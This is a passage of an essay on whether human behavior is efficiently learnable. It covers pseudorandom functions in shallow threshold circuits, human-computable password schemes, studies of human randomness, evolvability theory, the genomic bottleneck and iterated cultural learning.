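A single gate computes a weighted-sum rule, which linear programming can learn. Two layers of gates can compute parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the n input bits are 1. Gate k in the first layer outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1. The output gate weights these signals by +1, −1, +1 and so on, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. With three input bits, the total is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 if two of them are 1, and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 if all three are.

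Shallowness would help the observer a good deal if neurons could compute only AND, OR or NOT. Linial, Mansour and Nisan found an algorithm that learns circuits of such gates from uniformly random examples in quasi-polynomial time, as long as the number of layers is fixed. According to *Separating Circuits* (2021), these circuits therefore cannot compute functions that look random to attackers with that much time. But a neuron adds up many inputs, as threshold gates do, and those gates are powerful enough for cryptography.

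### Pseudorandom functions with few layers

Naor and Reingold found a pseudorandom function that threshold circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers, however long the question is. Its key is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. A prime p and a base g are public. To answer the question x₁x₂…xₙ, multiply a₀ by each aᵢ for which xᵢ = 1, and raise g to the resulting power:

F(x) = g^(a₀ · ∏_{xᵢ=1} aᵢ) mod p.

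In a toy example with p = 23, g = 2 and the key (3, 5, 7, 4), the question 101 selects 5 and 4. The exponent is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, and 2⁶⁰ leaves remainder 9 when divided by 23. The question 100 selects only 5, so the exponent is 3 × 5 = 15 and the answer is 16. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a circuit can multiply the selected numbers in a few layers instead of working through the question bit by bit.

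Krause and Lucks showed in 2001 that four layers of threshold gates can compute this function, so it fits easily into a hundred steps. They also showed that two-layer circuits with moderate-sized weights cannot compute any pseudorandom function, and left the three-layer case open.

The function's security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that an observer who sees gᵃ and gᵇ cannot tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. Naor and Reingold also gave a construction based on factoring. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) points out that Shor's quantum algorithms solve the problems underlying both constructions. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 might also affect them.

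Other shallow constructions rest on lattice problems, which no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently in general. Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen introduced one such approach, learning with rounding, in 2012. The key is a list of numbers. Alice multiplies each number in the question by the corresponding number in the key, adds the products, and reveals only a rounded version of the sum. For example, with the key (3, 5), the question (4, 7) gives 12 + 35 = 47, which is 7 modulo 10. If Alice reveals only whether the result is at least 5, her answer here is yes. An observer who saw each exact result could find the key by solving linear equations, but the rounded answers do not provide such equations.

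Qian builds a function of this general kind that threshold circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers. It is a weak pseudorandom function, meaning it looks random on random inputs but perhaps not on inputs the observer chooses. The proof assumes that certain problems about general lattices are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 applies to module lattices, which have extra structure.

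Under the same assumption, Qian proves that no efficient learner can learn all polynomial-size artificial neural networks from random examples, even if the networks have only two hidden layers. The result still holds when the examples contain no errors, the learner has a quantum computer, and its hypothesis doesn't have to be such a network.

These results describe what happens as questions get longer, not how many neurons a particular function needs. We can estimate that number for the encryption standard AES. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles its input in 10 rounds. Each round replaces 16 bytes using a fixed table with 256 entries, then rearranges them and combines their bits by parity.

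1. For each byte, 256 threshold gates detect which of the 256 possible values it has.
2. A second layer reads off the corresponding table entry.
3. Two more layers compute the parities, with the key built into the wiring.

This makes four layers per round, or 40 in total, and roughly 50,000 gates. At 5 milliseconds per layer, an answer would take 0.2 seconds. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so neither speed nor size would prevent it from computing a function that nobody knows how to learn. But such a circuit would need very exact wiring, and the estimate gives no reason to think any brain has it.

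### Noisy neurons

Neurons sometimes fail to fire when they should, or fire when they should not. If each of the 50,000 gates made a mistake 1 percent of the time, the circuit would make about 500 mistakes while computing each answer, and the output would be useless.

Von Neumann showed in 1956 how redundancy can solve this problem. Suppose the circuit contains 100 copies of every gate, and each copy's signal is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority of the 100 signals is then wrong less than once in ten trillion times. The gates that take the majority vote are unreliable too, so the circuit also needs 100 of these. About 10 of them will make a mistake, but the next vote corrects the errors before they accumulate.

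With 100 copies of each gate and a layer of voting after every original layer, the AES circuit would have about 10 million gates and 80 layers. It would use roughly one in 9,000 of the brain's neurons and produce its output in 0.4 seconds. The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the copies fail independently, since a disturbance that affected them all at once, such as a drug, could make the vote come out wrong.

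Noise left in the final answer does not help the observer. Suppose Alice's answers come from a pseudorandom function, but 10 percent of them flip at random. If an efficient learner could predict these noisy answers better than chance, a distinguisher could break the function by randomly flipping 10 percent of the noiseless answers and giving the results to the learner.

Much stronger noise would make Alice's answers as random as coin tosses. An agnostic learner would then succeed trivially, because no hypothesis could beat chance, but there would no longer be a hidden function to learn.

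### Secret functions that people can compute in their heads

A person could also compute such a function deliberately, as in mental arithmetic. In *The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017), Blum and Vempala ask whether someone can compute a function mentally so that an eavesdropper with a powerful computer cannot infer the answers to new questions. In their model, a person's long-term memory is large but slow to fill, and short-term memory holds two or three items.

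Blum and Vempala replace the usual distinction between polynomial and exponential time with specific limits. A person gets about a minute per answer, and an attacker trying to predict new answers gets 10²⁴ computing steps. They put "one-way functions" in quotation marks because the functions a person computes mentally need not meet the standard definition.

Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, designed a function for generating passwords. The user memorizes a secret digit for each of n images, which a computer assigns at random. To produce one digit of a password, the user looks at 14 images, numbered 0 to 13. If xᵢ is the secret digit for image i, the answer is

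x_j + x₁₂ + x₁₃ mod 10, where j = x₁₀ + x₁₁ mod 10.

In one of their examples, images 10 and 11 show lightning and a dog, whose secret digits are 9 and 3. These add up to 12, so j = 2, and the user looks at image 2, which has the digit 7. The last two images have the digits 4 and 5, so the answer is the last digit of 7 + 4 + 5 = 16, which is 6.

The first author memorized digits for 100 images in about two hours and, after some practice, averaged 7.5 seconds per answer. At that rate, a ten-digit password would take 75 seconds. These figures come from one motivated person, so they show that the task is possible but not how many people could do it.

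An attacker with unlimited time needs only a number of answers proportional to n. Blocki and colleagues conjecture that an efficient attacker needs about n^1.5, or 1,000 answers for 100 images, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. Two weaknesses in the function limit its security:

- One time in ten, j is 0, and the answer is x₀ + x₁₂ + x₁₃. The rest of the time, it matches this sum only by chance. Overall it matches 19 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and a statistical attack can exploit the difference with about n^1.5 answers.
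- Whenever the same two images appear in positions 10 and 11, j is the same. The answers are then linear equations in the secret digits. Only about one challenge in n² contains a particular pair in those positions, and the attacker needs about n equations, so this attack takes about n³ answers.

As evidence for the conjecture, Blocki and colleagues prove that no statistical algorithm can do much better than n^1.5. Such algorithms use the data only to estimate averages or other simple statistics, and they include most common learning methods. Solving linear equations is an exception, so the second attack needs separate treatment. Blocki and colleagues also prove that anyone who can predict new answers noticeably better than chance can approximately recover the secret digits, so an attacker cannot avoid the difficulty of recovering them by looking for another kind of rule.

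Blocki and colleagues also attacked the function with a standard constraint solver on a desktop computer. In two and a half days, it could not recover the digits for 100 images from 10,000 answers. For 50 images, it failed with 1,000 answers but succeeded in seven hours with 10,000. For 30 images, it took over two hours with 300 answers but 20 seconds with 10,000, so extra data again reduced computing time. The failures are weak evidence of security today, because the solver and computer are about a decade old.

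This function is not pseudorandom in the standard sense, because an attacker can break it efficiently with a polynomial number of answers. For 100 images, even the n³ attack would need about a million answers, which Alice could give in 87 days of answering nonstop.

Alice could make the function harder to learn by using more digits. If five digits determined j and she then added eleven others to x_j, both attacks would need about n⁶ answers, or 10¹² for 100 images. At the same pace per operation, each answer would take her about 27 seconds, so she could give only about 92 million in eighty years. But Blocki and colleagues mention another attack that uses fewer answers and more computing time. For this version, it would need about 10 million answers and 10¹⁶ steps, up to the same kinds of factors. Alice could supply the answers in under nine years of nonstop work, and a fast computer could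 carry out the steps.

The evidence is better on how ordinary people manage with simpler functions. In *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2017) taught two methods to 66 online workers. Both methods replace each letter of a website's name with a secret letter and add a fixed ending. The first uses a random table of letters, and the second derives the table from three memorized words. Participants took 21 minutes to learn the first method and 11 to learn the second. They typically produced an eight-character password in 19 seconds with the first and 25 with the second.

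Only 26 participants completed the last test a month later, and most of them used a button at least once to see their secret. Both methods are also easy to break, because an attacker needs to see only about seven passwords from the random table, or three to four from the three-word method.

Other simple schemes have also turned out to be weak. Rosenfeld (2016), in *Human-Usable Password Schemas*, proved that for several of them, an ordinary computer can extract everything that an attacker with unlimited time could. Golle and Wagner, in *Cryptanalysis of a Cognitive Authentication Scheme*, broke two picture-based schemes from 2006, recovering a user's key in a few seconds from a small number of observed logins. These results are a reason for caution about Blocki and colleagues' function, which has not been proved secure either.

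### What people do when they try to be random

If people had easy access to a pseudorandom function in their brains, they could use it whenever they wanted to be unpredictable. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested how unpredictable people can be. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) describes a game devised by the information theorist Claude Shannon. A player moves a lever left or right while a machine secretly predicts the move. The machine scores a point if its prediction is right, and otherwise the player does. The machine searches the player's earlier moves for patterns and predicts that they will continue.

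*SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (2009), an online summary, describes a similar machine that Shannon's colleague Hagelbarger built from relays. A player who chose by tossing a coin would break even on average against any such machine. But a modern program in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) beat most of its human opponents. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who tried to produce random coin flips won only 33 percent of their plays against a predictor. Only 7 percent of their 100-flip sequences passed a statistical test of randomness, compared with 98 percent of truly random ones.

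Predictions improve when they are based on data from the same person. Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, asked 20 students to say random digits from 1 to 9, one per second, in two series of 300. An algorithm used the patterns in one series to predict the other. Given the previous seven digits, it was right 27 percent of the time on average and 46 percent for the most predictable student, compared with 11 percent by chance. It was less accurate when it used another student's series.

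These habits are distinctive enough to identify people. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021), 115 people each produced two series of 300 digits. A similarity measure scored two series by the same person higher than two series by different people about 96 percent of the time. It worked almost as well for 20 people who returned a week later. Birth dates, postal codes and telephone numbers did not explain the patterns.

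*An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* (Angelike and Musch, 2025) models such sequences using three simple tendencies: how often people repeat a number, how far apart on the response pad they choose successive numbers, and how strongly they favor numbers they have not used for a while.

Predictions are much weaker when the predictor has little context and no information about the individual. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) collected 21,975 strings of eight imagined coin flips from 471 people. The researchers told participants they would be paid only if a computer could not confidently identify their strings as human. They then predicted the eighth flip from the first seven, using a table of how often each string occurred.

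With enough data, no method that sees only those seven flips can do better than such a table. The table's mean squared error was 0.243, compared with 0.250 for always predicting a probability of ½, so someone guessing from the table would be right at most about 58 percent of the time.

All these results are evidence against an accessible pseudorandom function, since no feasible predictor would beat chance against one. But the algorithm that predicted 27 percent of the students' digits was wrong about the other 73 percent. Some of these errors may come from noise in the brain, and some from habits that the algorithm missed. A hidden pseudorandom function could in principle account for some of them too, and by definition no efficient statistical test could distinguish its output from noise.

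Repeating exactly the same situation would help separate noise from a fixed function, because the function would give the same answer each time. This is difficult with people because they remember the first attempt.

### Running such a function and depending on one

The password research supports the claim that people can deliberately compute functions that are hard to learn from a limited number of answers, but not that ordinary behavior depends on such functions. In Blocki and colleagues' scheme, a computer chooses the secret digits, and the user must memorize them and follow an artificial procedure. They avoid an older protocol in which users occasionally answer at random, because people are bad at producing random numbers, which might make the protocol easy to break.

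Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, given their limited working memory, and suggests that the algorithms they do run may resemble those programmers have already written down. In that case, a learner could find the general procedure in its training data. It would still lack Alice's key, as the password function shows, but it would only have to search for the key, not the whole program. Guerzhoy also points out that nobody has shown that functions like cryptographic hashes arise naturally in human behavior.

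Even daily use of such a function would affect little of a person's behavior. If Alice logs in ten times a day with a ten-digit password, she spends twelve and a half minutes computing digits, about 1.3 percent of a sixteen-hour day.

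## What evolution adds

A person who uses the password scheme acquires a hard-to-predict function on purpose, but if Alice's ordinary behavior depended on one, evolution or experience would have had to put it in her brain. Three reasons to think that behavior shaped by evolution must be learnable are that the genome is short, that evolution is a weak learner that a computer could imitate, and that evolution produced human brains, so finding them cannot be intractable.

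### A short genome

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, each one of four types, so it holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that a plain list of the brain's connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times as much. The genome therefore only has room for wiring rules, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors". The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome is long enough to list every connection.

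Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favors simple wiring rules that work in many situations. Human DNA could have been longer, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long. Zador therefore suspects that the bottleneck is an advantage.

If the genome alone fixed Alice's behavior, the candidates in the Occam bound would be genomes instead of lists of synapses, and one fixed simulator of development would turn each genome into a brain. With d = 6 × 10⁹, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01,

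m ≥ 20 × (0.69 × 6 × 10⁹ + 4.6) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁰.

Alice would need about 66 lifetimes of nonstop answering, compared with 11 million for a brain of 10¹⁵ bits. The number falls further if the learner starts with a reference genome. If Alice's DNA differs from it at 3 million positions, or one in a thousand, each difference takes about 33 bits to list, and the whole list takes about 10⁸ bits. The bound is then 1.1 lifetimes.

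This saves data, but the learner still needs a fast way to search the possible genomes, whose number has 1.8 billion digits. A 128-bit key for the AES cipher would take up only 64 nucleotides, and the cipher's lookup table another 1,024. The rest of AES is repetitive, so a short set of wiring rules could describe it. Limiting the description's length therefore cannot exclude pseudorandom functions.

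A key in Alice's DNA would be easier to steal than one in her memory. An observer who knew the design could read the key from a saliva sample. If the observer had the genomes of all 8 billion living people, they could also test each person's key against Alice's answers.

Later experiments support Zador's idea that short rules can encode useful abilities. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small artificial neural network as the genome of a larger one. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on a task and fitting the small one to the resulting connection strengths.

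A genome of about 2,000 numbers produced a network with 600,000 connections that recognized handwritten digits with 94 percent accuracy before any further training, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained network. For small color photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76 percent accuracy, compared with 89 percent after full training. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression.

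Compression also seemed to remove some odd solutions. Simulated cheetahs that learned from scratch often moved by tumbling or sliding on their backs. Cheetahs with a compressed genome ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. If evolution had a similar effect on people, their innate behavior would be more regular and perhaps easier to learn.

But Shuvaev and colleagues chose tasks that networks were already known to learn. They also found the genomes with gradient descent, the standard training method, which uses far more information than natural selection does. Their results show that some learnable networks have short descriptions. The argument from the genome depends instead on the claim that networks with short descriptions are learnable, and a network that computes AES is a likely counterexample.

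The genome also leaves out much of what determines Alice's behavior. Zador points out that rats are born ready to map their surroundings but have to learn the particular places, and that people are born ready to notice faces but have to learn whose they are. The 100 secret digits in the password scheme are 332 bits that are not in the user's DNA. Even a learner that knew Alice's whole genome would have to work out what her experiences had added. A short genome would make her learnable only if a fast algorithm could search the wiring rules that genomes contain and experience added little that the learner could not find.

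### Evolution as a learner

In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treats evolution as a form of learning and asks which mechanisms it can reach in a feasible number of generations. *The Learning Power of Evolution*, by Feldman and Valiant, gives gene regulation as an example. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and how much protein each one produces depends on the levels of the other proteins. The forms these dependencies can take must be varied enough to do what biology requires, but limited enough for evolution to find the right ones and adjust them when the environment changes.

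The model has four parts.

1. **Representation.** An organism meets conditions x₁, …, xₙ, each +1 or −1, such as whether a certain protein is present. An ideal function f gives the best response, also +1 or −1, to every combination. The genome represents a function r, the organism's actual response.
2. **Mutation.** An efficient random procedure produces variants of r. Because populations are limited, the number of variants per generation is at most polynomial in n and 1/ε.
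3. **Fitness.** The performance of r is its correlation with the ideal function,

   Perf(r) = E_{x∼D}[f(x) · r(x)],

   where D is the distribution of conditions that organisms meet. Performance is 1 if r is always right, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong. A limited number of experiences gives an estimate of it.
4. **Selection.** A variant is beneficial if its estimated performance is higher than that of r by at least a tolerance t, and neutral if the difference is smaller than t. A beneficial variant replaces r if there is one. Otherwise a neutral variant does, which may be r itself.

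A class of ideal functions is evolvable if a single choice of representation and mutation procedure works for every function in the class from every starting point. The choice works if, with probability at least 1 − ε, performance exceeds 1 − ε after polynomially many generations.

Suppose the best response is +1 exactly when x₁ and x₄ are both +1, all combinations are equally likely, and each mutation adds, removes or swaps one condition. One possible path is:

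| The organism responds +1 when | Correct responses | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 25% | −0.5 |
| x₂ is +1 | 50% | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ are +1 | 75% | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₄ are +1 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| x₁ and x₄ are +1 | 100% | 1 |

The condition on x₂ is irrelevant to the ideal response, but it helps at first because the organism is responding +1 too often. It disappears once the right conditions are in place.

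Valiant proves that evolution can find every rule of this kind when all combinations are equally likely. The proof allows on the order of n log(n/ε) generations and, for each variant, on the order of (n/ε)⁶ trials. For 100 conditions and 95 percent correct responses, that is about 10¹⁸ trials per variant, whereas the learner that crosses out failed conditions needed only 2,290 answers for the same accuracy.

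A learner with examples of the ideal function can imitate evolution. It generates the same variants, uses the examples to estimate how often each is right, and applies the same selection rule. Every evolvable class is therefore efficiently learnable. Alice's own answers can serve as the examples if they differ from the ideal function too rarely to change which variants the rule selects.

Feldman showed in 2008 that a class is evolvable in this model exactly when an efficient learner can learn it from correlational statistical queries. Such a learner proposes a function g and receives an estimate of E[f(x) · g(x)], which is the fitness of an organism that behaves like g. It never sees individual examples. Evolution can do no more than this learner because selection uses only these estimates, and it can do as much because mutations can carry out the queries. Roughly, a mutation adds a little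 of g to the organism's behavior. If g correlates with f, the mutation spreads, and the genome then contains the answer to the query.

In *Robustness of Evolvability*, Feldman shows that the equivalence holds under many changes to the selection rule but depends on how fitness is measured. If responses can be graded and the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size, evolution can learn everything that is learnable from general statistical queries, which can also measure how often the examples have some other property, such as a +1 response together with many positive conditions. Even with Valiant's measure, evolution is about as powerful as general statistical queries when the distribution of conditions is fixed and known, but it is weaker when one mutation procedure must work for every distribution.

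Evolution is still a weaker learner than one given examples, as parity functions show. In a parity function, the response is +1 if an odd number of the conditions in some unknown set are +1. A learner can find the set by solving linear equations from slightly more than n examples, where n is the total number of conditions. But when all combinations of conditions are equally likely, any two different parities agree exactly half the time. An organism whose set is wrong in a single place is therefore no fitter than one that responds at random, so selection cannot favor it for being close.

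Organisms that compute something other than a parity do no better. The squares of a variant's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to 1, so at most a million parities can have a correlation of 0.001 or more with it. If n is 100, there are about 10³⁰ parities, and evolution would have to try around 10²⁴ variants before one had a correlation that large with a typical parity. Valiant admits that parities may look biologically unnatural, but replies that the theory predicts this.

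Pseudorandom functions are not evolvable either, because if they were, an efficient learner could learn them by simulating evolution. Selection would again have almost no differences in fitness to act on, since every variant it could feasibly reach would have a fitness near 0 for almost every key. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, whereas the result for parities needs no unproved assumption.

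### What selection does not control

Valiant's theorem implies that behavior is learnable if selection has brought it close to an ideal function from an evolvable class. But selection does not control details that affect fitness too little. Suppose Alice's ancestors met one kind of situation once in 10,000 experiences. A mutation that made every response to it wrong would lower performance by 0.0002. With a tolerance of 0.001, that mutation is neutral, so Alice may respond to such situations by whatever rule her brain happens to contain. An experimenter might test her only on such situations. The same problem arises if two responses are equally good, because selection then favors neither.

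Accidental rules are not necessarily simple. In 2000 Goldreich proposed a candidate one-way function that computes each output bit by applying the same small rule to a few randomly chosen input bits. So a function might be hard to invert even though nobody designed it and selection did not favor it. But selection does not maintain neutral machinery, so mutations would eventually damage anything as exact as the AES circuit. Many accidental details may also be side effects of simpler mechanisms that selection did shape. The theorem does not settle which of these cases is more common.

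Evolution can also build complex functions in stages. Valiant's theorem covers one stage with one ideal function. If a different function then becomes beneficial, mechanisms from the first stage can supply the inputs for the second, and so on. Valiant calls this evolvable target pursuit and notes that it can produce circuits of any complexity, as long as each layer is beneficial when it appears.

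A learner with examples of every intermediate target could follow the same route. An observer of Alice sees only the situations and her final answers, not what the layers in between compute, and this can make learning much harder. For example, each step of AES combines only a few bits, and functions of a few bits are easy to evolve in Valiant's model, but nobody knows how to learn the whole cipher from its inputs and outputs. It is hard to imagine an environment that would reward every step of AES in turn, but the theorem does not rule out a less artificial sequence of stages whose final product is just as hard to learn.

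Valiant conjectures that if biological evolution is more powerful than the model allows, it is still no more powerful than PAC learning. Even so, a learner would need the kind of feedback that evolution had at each stage, and a record of the finished organism's behavior may not provide it.

The argument from evolvability is therefore strongest for behavior that evolved toward a single target and still occurs in the situations where it mattered for survival. A mouse's defensive response to a looming shape may be an example. Alice's answers to 100-bit strings are not an example, because no ancestor's survival depended on them.

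### From the origin of humans to one person's answers

In 1972 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to Hao Wang that the laws of physics were as unlikely to form a human body as the air was to separate by chance into its components. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that evolution could certainly produce a human given exponential time, but Gödel doubted that geological time was enough.

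*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) starts instead from the fact that humans exist. If Earth is a physical system, then a physical process produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is computationally intractable if P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The unlikely event might reflect a selection effect, since nobody would exist to ask the question on planets where it did not happen.

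Guerzhoy directs the argument at people who think that no feasible physical process can produce human-level language and who take P ≠ NP for granted. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP, as a few experts do, than to believe in such an unlikely event.

A third possibility is that evolution solved an easy instance of a problem that is intractable in general. Guerzhoy noted that satisfiability has such instances, and evolution on Earth had to solve only one. Evolution also had enormous resources, which Zador puts at countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Its success does not show that a general method exists or that a computer could feasibly repeat the search.

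*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) criticizes a related appeal to evolution. Three theories in cognitive science assume that evolution gave people efficient strategies or specialized mental modules, and use this to explain how people can think fast enough. The paper argues that these theories only move the intractable problem to evolution, which would have had to find the strategies or modules. Guerzhoy's argument suggests the reply that evolution did find something that works. But knowing that evolution succeeded does not reveal what it found, so someone who wants to give a learner the same advantages must still find them.

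Even if Guerzhoy's argument succeeds, it is about producing some organism that uses language, and any such organism would do. Predicting Alice requires finding the rule that one particular organism follows, which can be far harder. Anyone can produce a 128-bit key by tossing a coin 128 times, but finding someone else's key may take 3.4 × 10³⁸ trials.

Suppose that, in an evolved species, development gives each newborn 128 random bits, and a circuit in the brain uses them as the key of a pseudorandom function that determines some of that individual's answers. Once the circuit has evolved, each new individual needs only fresh random bits. All members of the species could use language, P could differ from NP, and nothing exponentially unlikely need have happened, yet no efficient learner could predict those answers.

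Evolution also used different information, selecting variants by whether they survived and reproduced, while a learner of Alice's behavior has a record of what she did. By the extended Church–Turing thesis, a computer with enough resources could simulate Earth's history and might produce language users that way, but it would not be learning from human data.

Guerzhoy's taxonomy has a separate category for the claim that human-level language is computationally feasible but that language models cannot learn it from feasible amounts of data. Guerzhoy notes that such claims depend on assumptions like P ≠ NP. But people can make this claim without believing that producing humans was intractable, so they do not have to accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event occurred.

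The possible selection effect would matter in a world without one-way functions, where the running time of Hirahara and Nanashima's learner grows exponentially with computational depth. An outcome with probability 2⁻⁶⁰ on each planet is likely to occur on at least one of 2⁶⁰ planets, so observers might find themselves with brains of unusually high computational depth. Much of that depth would presumably lie in the design that all humans share. Researchers could study that design once and build it into the learner, which would then only have to learn what is particular to Alice.

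Unless humans were an extraordinary accident, their origin is evidence that some physical process can produce human-level language with the resources of a planet. That makes it more plausible that a machine could pass as some human being. Concluding that a learner can predict Alice also requires assuming that identifying an individual's rule from its behavior is about as easy as producing an individual. That assumption is false for the imagined species.

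## What development and cultural transmission add

In the imagined species, each newborn gets a random key, and nobody else can learn to predict the answers that depend on it. Human languages and customs cannot depend on such a key, because children have to learn them from the people around them.

### The argument from children

By about age five, children speak the language of their community. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites ranges of 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million words for the first five years.

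One can argue from these facts as follows:

1. Within a few years, and from at most about 60 million words, a child learns the language and many of the norms of the surrounding community by observing other people's behavior.
2. The same child would have learned a different language in a different community. The child's brain therefore contains a procedure that works for a whole class of languages.
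3. That brain is a bounded physical device, so by the extended Church–Turing thesis, a computer can imitate it efficiently.
4. Therefore an efficient learner exists for the part of behavior that children acquire from others.

Without the second premise, the conclusion would be trivial, because a program with English built in would need no data to learn it. Most of the evidence is about language, and the argument applies to norms only to the extent that children infer them the same way they infer language.

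The argument limits what languages can be like. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, a brain performs at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in five years, or about 2⁸⁴. No child could find a 128-bit key by trying candidates, even at one operation per candidate. If English grammar depended on such a key and children had to infer the key from speech, English could not be passed on.

The Occam bound gives a rough estimate of how much a child could learn. Suppose each of 30 million words counts as one independent example, which is generous because neighboring words are closely related. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the child could then learn any language that takes at most about 2 million bits (270 kilobytes) to describe, beyond what the brain contains at birth.

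### Languages that pass from learner to learner

Children learn from people who themselves learned as children. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) defines iterated learning as a process in which a person acquires a behavior by observing someone who acquired it in the same way, so each learner's output becomes the next learner's data.

They tested its effects on 80 students, in eight chains of ten. The students learned an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiraled. The first student in each chain learned random labels of two to four syllables. Every student saw 14 of the pictures with their labels and then labeled all 27. The next student learned from a random 14 of those answers. The students did not know about the chains,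 and many did not notice that the test included new pictures.

In the first four chains, the average difference between one student's labels and the previous student's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.75 from the first generation to the last. Late in some chains, students gave all 27 items exactly the same labels as the previous student had, including 13 items they had never seen. They could do this because the languages had become simple, with between two and five distinct labels instead of the original 27. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and everything that spiraled was "poi".

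A language with so few words is easy to learn but not very useful. In the other four chains, whenever a label applied to several pictures, the researchers showed the next student only one of them. These languages ended with between 12 and 23 labels, and the error still fell by 0.43. In one chain, the labels came to consist of three parts, for color, shape and motion, with one exception. This system, which nobody had designed, let students label new pictures by combining parts they knew.

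Four chains per condition is a small sample. Beckner and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the data in *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task* and found that the labels became more systematic at first, then apparently less so. They attribute the apparent decline to chance. In their own experiment, with 24 chains of ten generations, the languages again became more systematic, although the trend leveled off before the end. *Language evolution in the lab* describes a large study in which children made more mistakes than adults, but their languages also became more learnable.

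This effect does not require meaning. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people only to recall a set of sequences, and language-like patterns still emerged over generations of learners.

Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, apply the same idea to real languages. They argue that languages are easy to learn because they have adapted to the brains that learn them, whereas many linguists credit universal grammar, a set of innate principles that all human languages obey. For example, English speakers tend to put short phrases before long ones and Japanese speakers tend to do the reverse, and both orders reduce the load on memory.

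They also argue that universal grammar could not have evolved. Languages change much faster than genes, so genes could not have adapted to any one set of arbitrary grammatical principles. Separated populations would also have adapted to different languages. In a 2008 commentary listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Hancock objects that comparing language to an organism adds nothing to decades of work on how general and language-specific abilities interact. This objection does not affect the narrower point that people cannot pass on a language children fail to learn.

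### A pseudorandom custom in a chain

A toy transmission chain shows what would happen to a pseudorandom rule. Suppose a custom allows or forbids an action in each of 1,024 situations, one for each 10-bit string. The founders decide using a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, which allows the action in 512 of them.

Each generation consists of one learner, who sees the previous learner's verdicts on a random half of the situations, 512 in all. If a rule such as "allow it exactly when bit 3 is 1" fits all of these verdicts, the learner adopts that rule. Otherwise the learner memorizes them and tosses a coin for each remaining situation. No efficient learner could do noticeably better on the remaining situations.

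The first learner copies 512 verdicts and gets about 256 of the others right by luck, which makes 75 percent. If a learner agrees with the founders on a share a of the situations, the next one agrees on a/2 + 1/4. After t generations the share is

½ + (½)^(t+1).

If learners instead forbid the action whenever they have not seen a verdict, the number of situations in which they allow it halves in each generation.

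| Generation | Agreement with the founders if learners toss coins | Situations allowed if learners forbid when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100% | 512 |
| 1 | 75% | 256 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 128 |
| 5 | 51.6% | 16 |
| 10 | 50.05% | 0.5 on average |

With coin tosses, the founders' rule is gone after ten generations, and the verdicts are no more regular than before. With a default of "forbid", the custom soon becomes to forbid every case, which every later learner reproduces perfectly. The languages in the first four chains of the experiment lost most of their words in a similar way. If the founders had used the rule about bit 3, it would have survived unchanged in both cases.

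A pseudorandom rule could survive if every learner saw all 1,024 verdicts and memorized them. Vocabulary survives this way. Nothing about the sound of "dog" suggests its meaning, but children hear the word often enough to memorize it. A machine can memorize such a list too.

The founders could also tell their successors the key. Twelve words from a list of 2,048 carry 132 bits, so a secret society could pass the key on as a short phrase. Outsiders who saw only the verdicts could not learn the custom, however many generations kept it. The chain argument therefore applies only to behavior that people learn by observing what others do.

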